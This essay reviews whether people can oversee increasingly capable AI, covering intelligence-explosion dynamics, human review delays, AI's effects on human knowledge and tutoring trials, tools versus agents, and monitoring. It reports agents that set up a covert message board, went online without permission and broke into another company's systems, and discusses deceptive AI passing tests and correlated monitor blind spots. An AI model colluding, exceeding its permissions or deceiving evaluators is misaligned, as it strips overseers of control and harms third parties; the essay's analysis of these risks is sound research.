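Better results in AI research, unlike those in chemistry, also improve the AI systems doing the research. Chan and colleagues examine whether this could cause the intelligence explosion that Chollet ruled out, in which years of progress would take only months. More AI labour produces more improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The ratio of the first effect to the second is r. Progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

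Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At their average, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today. But the estimates rest on little data, and in two of the three areas r could plausibly be below 1. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the work and that computing power is not a bottleneck.

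A human step in each round of AI development would greatly affect how capabilities grow, because it adds a delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capabilities can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor, quickly approaches zero. Any fixed delay rules that out, however large the improvement in each round, although progress could still become extremely fast.

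A human review of fixed length slows AI development more as training gets faster. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If people then spent a week deciding whether the model was safe to use, they would add about 8% to a three-month development cycle, which a careful company might gladly accept. If AI research cut training to a week, the same review would double the length of the cycle. If training took only a day, the review would take up seven of every eight days.

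### Which steps people still do, and why

People still do some steps because AI cannot do them well enough. In AI research, the main one is deciding what to work on. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have little to train models on for choosing research directions, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was right.

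Anthropic's essay has some evidence that this gap is narrowing. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. It preferred the choice of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers, because the company had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

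In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments and shared their findings as they went. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which suggests that somebody still had to check whether a high score reflected real progress.

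Anthropic doubts that the remaining gap would hold progress back for long. The essay argues that AI rarely advances through great insights. Most of the work is making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This may be true of AI research, but the argument is weaker in fields such as medicine, where a failed experiment could kill a patient.

Other steps remain human by choice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A model could produce an answer to such questions, but the company keeps people in charge because a bad decision could have severe consequences and nobody can yet be sure what an AI would do with the authority. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the same kind of reason in *Measuring model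 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight "given our uncertainties about alignment", meaning whether AI systems will reliably do what people intend.

There are good grounds for this caution. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to complete security tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But a company that keeps people in charge by choice can reverse that choice, and by Amdahl's law it will have more to gain from reversing it each year.

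Law keeps people in some roles whatever AI can do. Voters elect legislators, and in most countries only a judge can send someone to prison. European Union data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Legal requirements bind every competitor in a country, so they withstand competition better than a company's own policy. But they can't protect a firm from rivals abroad, and legislators can repeal them. Korinek has called the jobs that a society reserves for people "nostalgic", since they survive only if people still want a person in them.

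Some of the slowest steps consist of waiting rather than human work. As Anthropic's essay notes, the only way to learn what a drug does over decades of use is to wait, however intelligent the researcher. An AI-only system would have to wait too, so people don't fall behind during these steps and can use the time to catch up on what the AI has done.

Margondai and colleagues conclude that people should move towards specifying what AI should do, verifying the results and overseeing the process. They admit that this shift hardly shows yet in jobs data. The shift would also leave people with far more to oversee. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. If a company with 5,000 human researchers required a person to check everything, each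 of them would be responsible for the output of 4,000 AI researchers and, in an eight-hour day, would have about seven seconds for each.

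## What using AI does to human knowledge

AI can teach people things that no human had discovered, but it can also take over the work through which people used to learn. The reply to Hinton leaves out these effects because it treats human culture as something that stays the same once people use AI every day. It therefore assumes that people will keep the extremely deep knowledge of the field needed to judge an AI researcher's work in seven seconds.

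### Discoveries that pass from machines to people

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can retain a strategy discovered by a machine after the machine is no longer present. Its 1,155 participants played a game on maps of 12 points joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and each link added or subtracted points, from −50 to +400. A player who always took the best available link could earn about 2,000 points, while one who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach the 400-point links and earn up to 2,650. People tend to avoid losses, so they rarely discovered the higher-scoring strategy.

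The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines, small neural networks that had practised on 1,000 maps in about five minutes, the time a person took to play six. All players in later generations were people. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, watched that player's moves on four maps, and copied them. These players also had to show the next generation how to play on maps they had never seen, so they could not rely on memorised moves. Players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which.

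In the 15 populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy, which was to take some losses early, and four others learned it. In the 15 with machines, people always picked it up at first. Nine of these populations still had it in the last generation, but the other six had lost it, even though it is simple enough to state in one sentence. The average lead of the populations with machines over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation that learned from machines to 229 in the last.

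Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they did before. In their pilot experiments, people found the simplest strategies without help and could not learn the ones that needed a long, exact series of moves. In simulations, good strategies also died out when scores were so noisy that learners could not tell whom to copy. Visible improvement is the hardest of the three conditions to meet outside a game, for instance in medicine.

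Some discoveries never become human knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives biologists answers they use all the time, but it has not taught them how to make those predictions. If the program disappeared, they would keep the shapes it had already predicted but lose the ability to predict new ones.

Board games meet all three conditions. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, observers called its strategy "alien". Brinkmann and colleagues cite research showing that people have since become significantly better at Go, although a study of opening moves found subtler changes that look less alien given the game's history. In chess, researchers extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Grandmasters could apply the concepts after seeing only a few examples. That work also suggests that first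 testing whether another AI can learn a machine's ideas from examples could help identify which ones people could learn.

Go professionals who study with a program still lose to it, but they understand the game better, and they keep that understanding when they play without the program. Mathematicians do not yet have that kind of understanding of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

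### Better copying and less variety

Human skills improve because learners copy well and because their results vary, which gives the next generation a few unusually good ones to copy. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, argue that generative AI helps with the copying but reduces the variety. They distinguish two ways of using it. People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions and still produce most of the work themselves. People who use it as a substitute type a short request and hand in more or less what they get. (This is a distinction between ways of working. A person can use AI as a complement without the pair achieving complementarity.)

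Zhong and colleagues model both uses with Henrich's equation, in which a is the loss in copying and b is the spread of results. They also multiply the result by a constant, which affects the speed of change but not its direction. In their main comparison, using AI as a complement cuts a by 20% and b by 5%, and using it as a substitute halves both. The table applies those cuts to a skill with a = 7 and b = 1 in a group of 1,000 learners.

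| Use of AI | Loss (a) | Spread (b) | How far the average learner falls below the person they copy | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 6.42 | +0.48 |
| As a complement | 5.6 | 0.95 | 5.05 | +1.51 |
| As a substitute | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.21 | +0.24 |

With AI as a substitute, the group improves half as fast as it would without AI and less than a sixth as fast as it would with AI as a complement. This is because the next generation has to learn from the best learner, and the substitute halves that person's lead over the average, from 6.91 to 3.45. The substitute still looks best to an individual learner, because it halves the distance to the expert.

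People tend to adopt whatever brings good results now, so the use of AI as a substitute spreads. In one pair of simulations, the population that used substitutes was ahead at first, but the one that used complements overtook it after 18 generations. The substitute took over when everyone could learn from everyone else. But when 85% of contacts were within a person's own group, a group that used AI as a complement had time to pull ahead, and the others then adopted its methods. As in Derex and Boyd's experiment with the virtual remedy, a group gained from keeping some distance from others.

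How much the complement helps depends on how hard the skill is to learn. Zhong and colleagues' simulations of AI's effect start from an easier skill, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. By the same equation, it grows by 2.74 per generation without AI, 2.76 with a complement and 1.37 with a substitute. The complement adds almost nothing because little of the skill is lost in copying. For a harder skill, with a = 8, a thousand learners without AI would lose 0.52 per generation. A complement would turn that loss into a gain of 0.71, while a substitute would only halve it. AI may therefore help most with crafts and subjects that are dying out because they are hard to learn.

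Zhong and colleagues did not measure these cuts. They chose their values partly so that the simulated population would respond to AI, and they admit that Henrich's equation has little quantitative support. AI might also shorten each generation. If people using substitutes went through two rounds of learning in the time others took for one, they would improve as fast as people without AI.

The model also assumes that AI always narrows the range of results. In Brinkmann and colleagues' game, the machines widened it by supplying a strategy that almost nobody else had tried. They had found it by trial and error over a huge number of moves. But when thousands of people ask a language model for a story or a business plan, it tends to give them all something close to the most likely answer.

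### Evidence that ideas are becoming more alike

Experiments on writing and brainstorming mostly support the assumption that AI use reduces variety. Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Zhong and colleagues, found that generative AI made individual people's writing more creative but made their writing as a whole less diverse. Another study they cite found that ChatGPT reduced the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. At Procter & Gamble, AI made the proposals of researchers and commercial staff more alike. That helped each of them that day, but a company that relied on the two groups for differing views would have lost some of that variety.

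The effect depends on how people set up the AI. One study cited by Zhong and colleagues found that people's ideas became more varied when the AI took on different personas. The number of different systems people use may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, compares a single AI that everyone consults with several specialised ones that learn from local or topic-specific data. In the paper's mathematical model, replacing the specialised systems with the single one always makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate about at least one thing. A handful of companies now supply most of the AI that people use, which is closer to the single-AI case.

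### When people stop contributing

People also add to shared knowledge by working through problems in public, as programmers do when they answer each other's questions on the website Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, report research showing that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter, compared with similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. The number has kept falling since. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a faster answer, but the next person with the same problem can't find that answer by searching.

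The discussion may have moved elsewhere, for instance into private chats and companies' internal pages, so the decline doesn't prove that programmers know less. But where it has moved matters for the comparison with AI, because a company such as Cursor can train its model on its users' sessions, which other programmers cannot read. Knowledge that programmers used to share with each other would then reach them only through a product they pay for.

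*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how far such a decline could go. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who puts effort into a hard case learns about that patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She benefits from what she learns about the patient, but the benefit of adding to general knowledge goes mostly to other people. If an AI gives her good advice about the patient, she loses her main reason to make the effort, and her small contribution to general knowledge is lost too.

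General knowledge in the model has a precision, X, and it goes out of date as the world changes. From one generation to the next:

1 / (new X) = 1 / (X + L) + d

L is the precision that the present generation's learning adds to knowledge, and d is how much the world changes. Suppose d is 0.1 and L is 5. Knowledge then stays at a precision of 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI halves people's learning, reducing L to 2.5, and nothing else changes, knowledge falls and settles at about 3.9, which is a real loss but well short of a collapse.

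Knowledge collapses only if losing some of it leads to further loss. With less general knowledge, understanding a particular case is less valuable, so people learn less, which reduces general knowledge again. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this cycle can reduce knowledge to zero only if people cut their effort very sharply when the return to learning falls. When knowledge is already scarce, a fall of 16% or less in that return must be enough to halve their effort. In that case, there is a tipping point below which knowledge falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and if the AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting level.

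The paper draws the strange conclusion from this that people might be better off with less accurate AI. The Stone Center at MIT, which published the paper, explains the proposed policy in *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). Governments would first suspend AI that gives such personal advice until general knowledge recovered, then permanently limit its accuracy. A country that did this would have worse medical advice than its neighbours for years in return for a benefit nobody has measured, so it is hard to imagine a government trying it.

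The model's result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that advice about a particular case is worthless to people who lack general knowledge, but a patient can take the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. The second is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That was doubtful when the paper came out in February 2026, and AI's work in mathematics that autumn makes it untenable as a description of AI today. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI produces its own data, and there knowledge settles above zero.

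Critics have found other gaps. Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has estimated how sharply people cut their effort, although the whole result depends on it. The size of the cut probably varies between fields, and professions with compulsory training should be safer. People may also use the time that AI saves them to work on new problems and publish the answers. An essay called *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the generations in the model never overlap, whereas in reality an old surgeon can keep teaching younger colleagues what they no longer have a reason to find out for themselves.

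A complete collapse therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller stock of public human knowledge is plausible. The model's more useful result is that better pooling of what people learn makes them better off and a collapse less likely, even without limits on AI. Paying experts to write up the problems they solve would improve pooling, as would requiring companies to publish some of what they learn from their users.

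### Skill loss and the tutoring trials

Some of the loss may happen within individual people. Kallel and El Louadi describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which most people who had written essays with a language model could not quote their own essays afterwards. When the people who had used the model later had to write without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. The experiment was small and short, and neuroscientists disagree about what its brain measurements mean, so Kallel and El Louadi treat it as weak evidence.

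Randomised trials in schools and universities are better evidence because they follow hundreds or thousands of students for weeks or months. The trials reported in 2026 had conflicting results.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports one of the most encouraging trials of AI in classrooms, which Google ran with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons. In each of these lessons, the teacher explained the goal, had pairs of students work with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside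 organisation wrote and ran the tests.

An AI tutor seems to have harmed students at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors added a tutor based on GPT-4o to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor, and participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

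The two trials differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. In Sierra Leone, students used the AI in class, with a partner, on a task the teacher had set. At Maryland, they used it when they liked, and it seems to have replaced activities their instructors had designed. Only 5% of conversations in Sierra Leone were mainly attempts to get an answer. At Maryland, 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice and fewer than 1% were for comments on the student's own work. These categories don't match exactly, since asking for an explanation can be a good way to learn. The Maryland trial also used an older model and measured course grades. If those grades counted quizzes and assignments that students had skipped, part of the fall may reflect the skipped work rather than a lack of knowledge.

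*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray et al., 2026) avoided that problem by using supervised exams without AI. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied mathematics and business courses, and let instructors design their own AI tools, such as simulated clients for students to interview and coaches that answered questions with questions. Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes, but that can't be the full explanation, because instructors at Maryland also chose the tutor's course materials and could set it to tutor students instead of answering them directly.

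Most of the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI would give an answer. This fits the idea that students learn from the attempt itself, but the trial was too small to compare the designs. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a similar restriction directly and got the opposite result. They gave 334 students a textbook to study for an economics exam. Some also had an AI tutor from the start, while others could use it only after reading on their own. According to a summary, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, students with free access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. However, reading a chapter differs from attempting a problem, and these students were paid for doing well on the exam.

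Students can also ignore a tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that an AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy produced about the same gains as the website has produced without one. The typical student asked for its help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a related experiment on mathematics practice, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the best signs of lasting learning when the AI was part of a system that kept students on a topic until they had mastered it, though even that evidence was weak.

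When students do engage, AI can teach about as well as a person. *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutors among people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. In a study in British schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), human tutors checked every message an AI drafted and rewrote it where necessary. Their students solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students of human tutors working without AI. The study had only 165 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the tutors working with AI did at least as well as those working alone.

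Good AI tutors could therefore ease the burden of knowledge by shortening people's training, though a new copy of an AI model would still need no training.

### Practice that keeps people able to judge AI

These trials tested whether students could do the work without AI, not whether they became better at finding an AI's mistakes. Being able to do the work is probably necessary for judging an AI's answers but not enough, as the raters who missed AI errors in Shi and colleagues' study suggest. A direct test would be to train people with AI for several months, then give them a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and count how many they sorted correctly.

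The best guide so far is what worked when researchers took the AI away. People kept what they had learned when they had to use it themselves, such as by playing the next map, discussing the lesson or sitting an exam. They were more at risk of losing skills when they used AI to finish an assignment. The same program can be used for learning or just for finishing a task. A junior programmer who asks an AI to fix a bug gets working code, while one who guesses first and then asks why the guess was wrong may recognise the next bug without help.

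Extending an AI's work takes more than checking it. A mathematician who wants to apply the theta lifts in Claude's proof to a new problem has to know why they work and what else people have tried. Both are easier to find out in a field whose members have learned different things from different teachers and AI systems, and still write for each other.

Such practice takes time, and an employer under pressure from competitors will be tempted to cut it. But it doesn't have to slow the AI down. When a radiologist must approve every scan, each patient waits for her. If she instead spends an afternoon a week reading old scans without help, including some the AI got wrong, the AI can keep reading new ones. The hospital pays for her afternoon and keeps a radiologist who can still tell when the AI is making mistakes.

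## Whether humans with AI tools can match independent AI agents

A radiologist and the AI whose readings she checks are both supposed to be looking for the tumour. Hinton is more worried about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For those, premise 3 of the reply, that people can add AI to their side, has to hold against an opponent. This is an easier test in one way, because people don't have to beat the opponent at everything. A bank can stop a robbery with good vaults and alarms even if the robbers are cleverer than its guards. But an opponent, unlike a tumour, will also try to make people's tools fail.

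### The case for people with tools

Grace argues that AI agents may not be radically better than people who use tool AI. She wrote in 2022, when new programs had just let people make pictures from written descriptions. She points out that an AI artist working alone would have been much faster than a human with the tools of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human with the tools of late 2022. If people keep getting each new ability as a tool, agents might never have an overwhelming lead at important tasks.

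She thinks agents could still keep some advantages. It may be impossible to train an equally capable tool without producing an agent. Unlike a tool that does one step, an agent also knows the final goal and can fit every step to it. And using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. Someone quick at mental arithmetic uses it all day and may buy cheaper groceries, but probably doesn't make better investments, because anyone can get out a calculator for a large decision.

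Grace therefore expects agents to do best at brief tasks and in situations that change quickly. If she is right, people might do large, one-off jobs, such as advanced science, mainly with AI tools. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits this prediction poorly. Grace argues only that a smaller gap between people and agents would slow people's loss of control and leave time for remedies, such as subsidies for human work. She doesn't claim that people will do better than agents.

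Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) how people might come to have such tools. He expected companies to automate AI development piece by piece and so produce a growing range of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a chip. Together, these services could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. An agent that escaped its owner's control would then face governments and companies that had used equally advanced services for years to find software flaws and plan their defences. The argument assumes that potential targets have prepared, for example that a power station's owner has already bought the service that could protect it.

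The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they explain that human ability has never depended on biology alone, because it includes the tools people have mastered. A better AI therefore makes its users more capable too.

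They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, where fast computation is decisive, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most for control, because an AI that could persuade anyone to do anything could get a password from an employee instead of breaking into a computer.

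### What the critics say

In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on LessWrong objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about intelligence is true by definition. If people and their AI count as one unit, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the people. Chess players could have made the same claim, and the critic notes that Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that a person with an engine beat the strongest engine alone.

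The claim is meaningful only if it compares people who use AI with an AI that works without people. OpenAI makes this comparison in its definition of superintelligence, which, according to The Decoder, is AI that can outperform the smartest humans "even when AI assists them". The definition doesn't specify which AI assists them. If it were the superintelligence itself, they could give it the whole job and would do worse than it only if they slowed it down.

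The critic also thinks the two predictions are already failing. Language models now forecast better than the median member of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute projects they will match superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, by mid-2027. In one study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. Neither result refutes the predictions. Matching superforecasters falls short of clearly beating trained teams of them with tools, and changing people's minds in a debate is easier than getting them to harm themselves. But GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

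*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, objects that there is no reason to think the best human performance so far is the limit of ability. In 1980, someone looking for the best possible forecasters would have picked professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found superforecasters, who were better, and teams of superforecasters with good software later did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant the limit was fixed, and that better data and AI will keep improving human forecasts. With this reply, their claim holds only for people who have the AI.

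### Getting the tools to the defenders

In computer security, attackers and defenders have often had the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

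Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet was less secure in its early years, when a 15-year-old could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They think AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders and put poorly defended targets such as schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also say models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A developer that lets defenders use a new model first can therefore give them a head start of a few months.

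A hospital can easily waste those months. Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century. Slow adoption is comforting for workers who fear sudden unemployment, but it is bad for defenders because, as the two acknowledge, attackers aren't held back by an organisation's adoption process. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the hospital has to find the money and staff to fix every machine. Anthropic had already found that patching flaws was slower than finding them.

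Defenders' AI tools may also be older than the system they are defending against. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be the fastest adopters of their own models, since their staff are skilled at using them and face little regulation. A new model may therefore do much work inside the company before anyone outside can use it. If that model were pursuing its own goals, outsiders would have only weaker models to use against it, and the company's most capable tool would be another copy of the same model.

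Speed is also a problem, because many attacks on computer networks change quickly, and Grace expects agents to do best in such situations. If an intruder can copy a hospital's records in two minutes, a security program that waits five minutes for someone to approve disconnecting the server will act too late. The hospital can let the program disconnect servers by itself, within limits that staff set in advance, as trading firms do. This makes the defence fast enough, but it turns the tool into an agent. The pressure that removes people from other kinds of work applies here too, and it is stronger when waiting for a person lets an attack succeed.

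### Whether the tools would be loyal

Ordinary computer security relies on people knowing which programs are on their side. Nobody worries that Gmail's spam filter is plotting against them, as the AI Futures Project puts it. An intelligence agency can't be that sure of its staff, because an employee may be working for the other side however good the agency's passwords are. The AI Futures Project thinks very capable AI would put everyone in the agency's position.

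This makes the reply to Hinton partly circular. The dispute is about whether very capable AI will do what people intend, and anyone who replies that people will have such AI to protect them is assuming that their own AI will. If the defending AI and the dangerous one are copies of one model, they probably share many faults, so the defending AI may fail when people need protection.

People can still use one copy of a model to defend against another, because copies can behave differently when they have different instructions. If a criminal tells one copy to break into a bank, the bank can tell another to keep it out. A copy assigned to check for faults may catch them even when they come from the AI itself. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat. But that reviewer had no reason to help the cheats succeed, as a system that shared an opponent's goals would.

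Shared faults also limit how much safety people gain by adding more tools. Suppose a company uses three AI monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss at least 5% of dangerous actions, or at least 50 times as many. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help. The correlated errors of Claude and Gemini suggest that different companies' models can share blind spots too.

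Kapoor and Narayanan think people can control AI without first solving alignment. In their view, the defences that stop criminals will also stop a misaligned AI, because they protect the target no matter what attacks it. They also expect organisations to test an AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

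A deceptive AI could pass those early tests by behaving well until it had more power. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as an engineering problem, arguing that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which an outside attacker can't hide as easily as its own intentions, and that advances in AI also make deception easier to detect. Examining the internals gives defenders an advantage, but using AI to detect deception is a less independent check because people then have to trust the detector.

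People may not wait for the tests either, since an individual can start relying on an AI long before an institution has tested it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The figures probably come from different questions put to different groups.

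The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is near human level, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps people survive long enough to find something better. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic falls well short of AI improving itself without people, but it makes that exception harder to dismiss.

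### Tools that need less trust

Some tools require less trust than others. A spam filter that can only move messages to another folder can do only limited harm, even if it is hostile. Security engineers call the practice of giving a program only the access its job requires "least privilege". Other tools produce results that people can check. When a fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, an engineer can run the program on that input to confirm the crash. Rubinstein could likewise confirm Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude.

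Using a variety of AI tools can also help if they have different faults. Drexler argued that people could stop advanced systems from colluding by training them differently, giving them different tasks and restricting what they can remember and tell each other. But such restrictions have to work in practice. The OpenAI agents, for example, were supposed to be working separately but set up their own message board.

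Grace adds that a system can be useful without having far-reaching goals. She imagines one that tidies a house through a vast number of learned reactions, such as raising its hands when it enters the kitchen. It might tidy reliably without ever looking for new ways to keep houses tidy. Goals can also be short-term. A player who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money for better chess training. If most commercial AI is like this, people could safely use systems whose goals don't quite match their own, and they would face fewer dangerous agents.

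Some defences don't require trusting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening by companies that make DNA to order, which could block a dangerous sequence whether a criminal or an AI requested it. Such defences work best where an attacker must go through a few physical steps that people control.

But someone has to combine the results from narrow tools. An agent can fit every step to its goal, while a person with 40 separate tools has to decide what to ask each one and what the answers mean. The person can do this slowly or give the job to a general-purpose agent, which they would then have to trust. Many important answers are also hard to check. Engineers can test whether a patch stops a known attack, but a government has no similar test for whether an AI's ten-year defence plan serves the country or the AI.

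### Connecting brains to computers

If people are too slow for their tools, engineers could try to build a faster connection. A brain–computer interface records brain activity or stimulates the brain, usually through electrodes. Elon Musk's company Neuralink hopes such devices will bring people into "symbiosis" with AI, the same word Licklider used in 1960. This assumes that people think faster than they can speak or use their hands.

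The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister cast doubt on this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They surveyed how fast people type, move, perceive and memorise, and found that people act and decide at only about 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist, for instance, enters about ten characters a second, and each adds roughly one bit because the rest of the text makes it fairly predictable. Hitting a key harder adds nothing, since the text stays the same. (The estimate of 39 bits a second for speech is higher largely because it takes less account of context.)

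A person solving a Rubik's cube makes precise finger movements, but chooses only a few turns or sequences each second. The measure counts those choices and leaves out the control of each muscle. More electrodes could pick up more of the activity behind the movements without making the person choose faster. Zheng and Meister joke that a Neuralink device might eventually transmit language about as fast as a phone call does.

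The same limit applies to someone supervising AI. A security analyst might think for a minute about a suspicious login and then take two seconds to click "block". An interface that made the click instant would shorten the job by only 3%.

The limit may have a biological cause. Jiang notes that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their brain rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help to set this pace, because a brain has to send commands at a speed the body can use. If this conjecture is right, a person couldn't think a thousand times faster just by bypassing the body.

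One objection is that Zheng and Meister's evidence comes from people using their ordinary bodies. If the brain produces plans much faster than hands and voices can express them, tests of typing and talking would not show it. Jiang thinks only experiments can settle whether it does. Interfaces could also be useful without a huge increase in speed. They already help people who have lost the ability to speak, and they might make an AI tool as convenient to use as mental arithmetic, which would reduce one of the advantages Grace attributes to agents.

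Another objection is that 10 bits a second may be enough for control. Ten bits can pick one plan out of 1,024, and a few words can direct a great deal of work if the listener already knows what the speaker wants. A captain can order a ship to turn back in a few words, but the difficulty is knowing that it should, and a faster way to give the order doesn't help with that.

Sending information into the brain might help more if it sped up learning. Jiang thinks stimulation may do this, but doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's own hands, muscles and years of practice. Hinton similarly says that one brain's connection strengths are useless to another brain. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could transfer factual knowledge.

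A brain-computer interface could also speed up communication by predicting what its user means to say. But a brain may prepare several words before settling on one, or prepare an action and then cancel it, so the user has to confirm which predictions they mean. Confirming every prediction slows communication back to their own pace. If they confirm only some, the AI decides more of what they say, and they have to trust it more than they would a chatbot, whose words they can read before sending.
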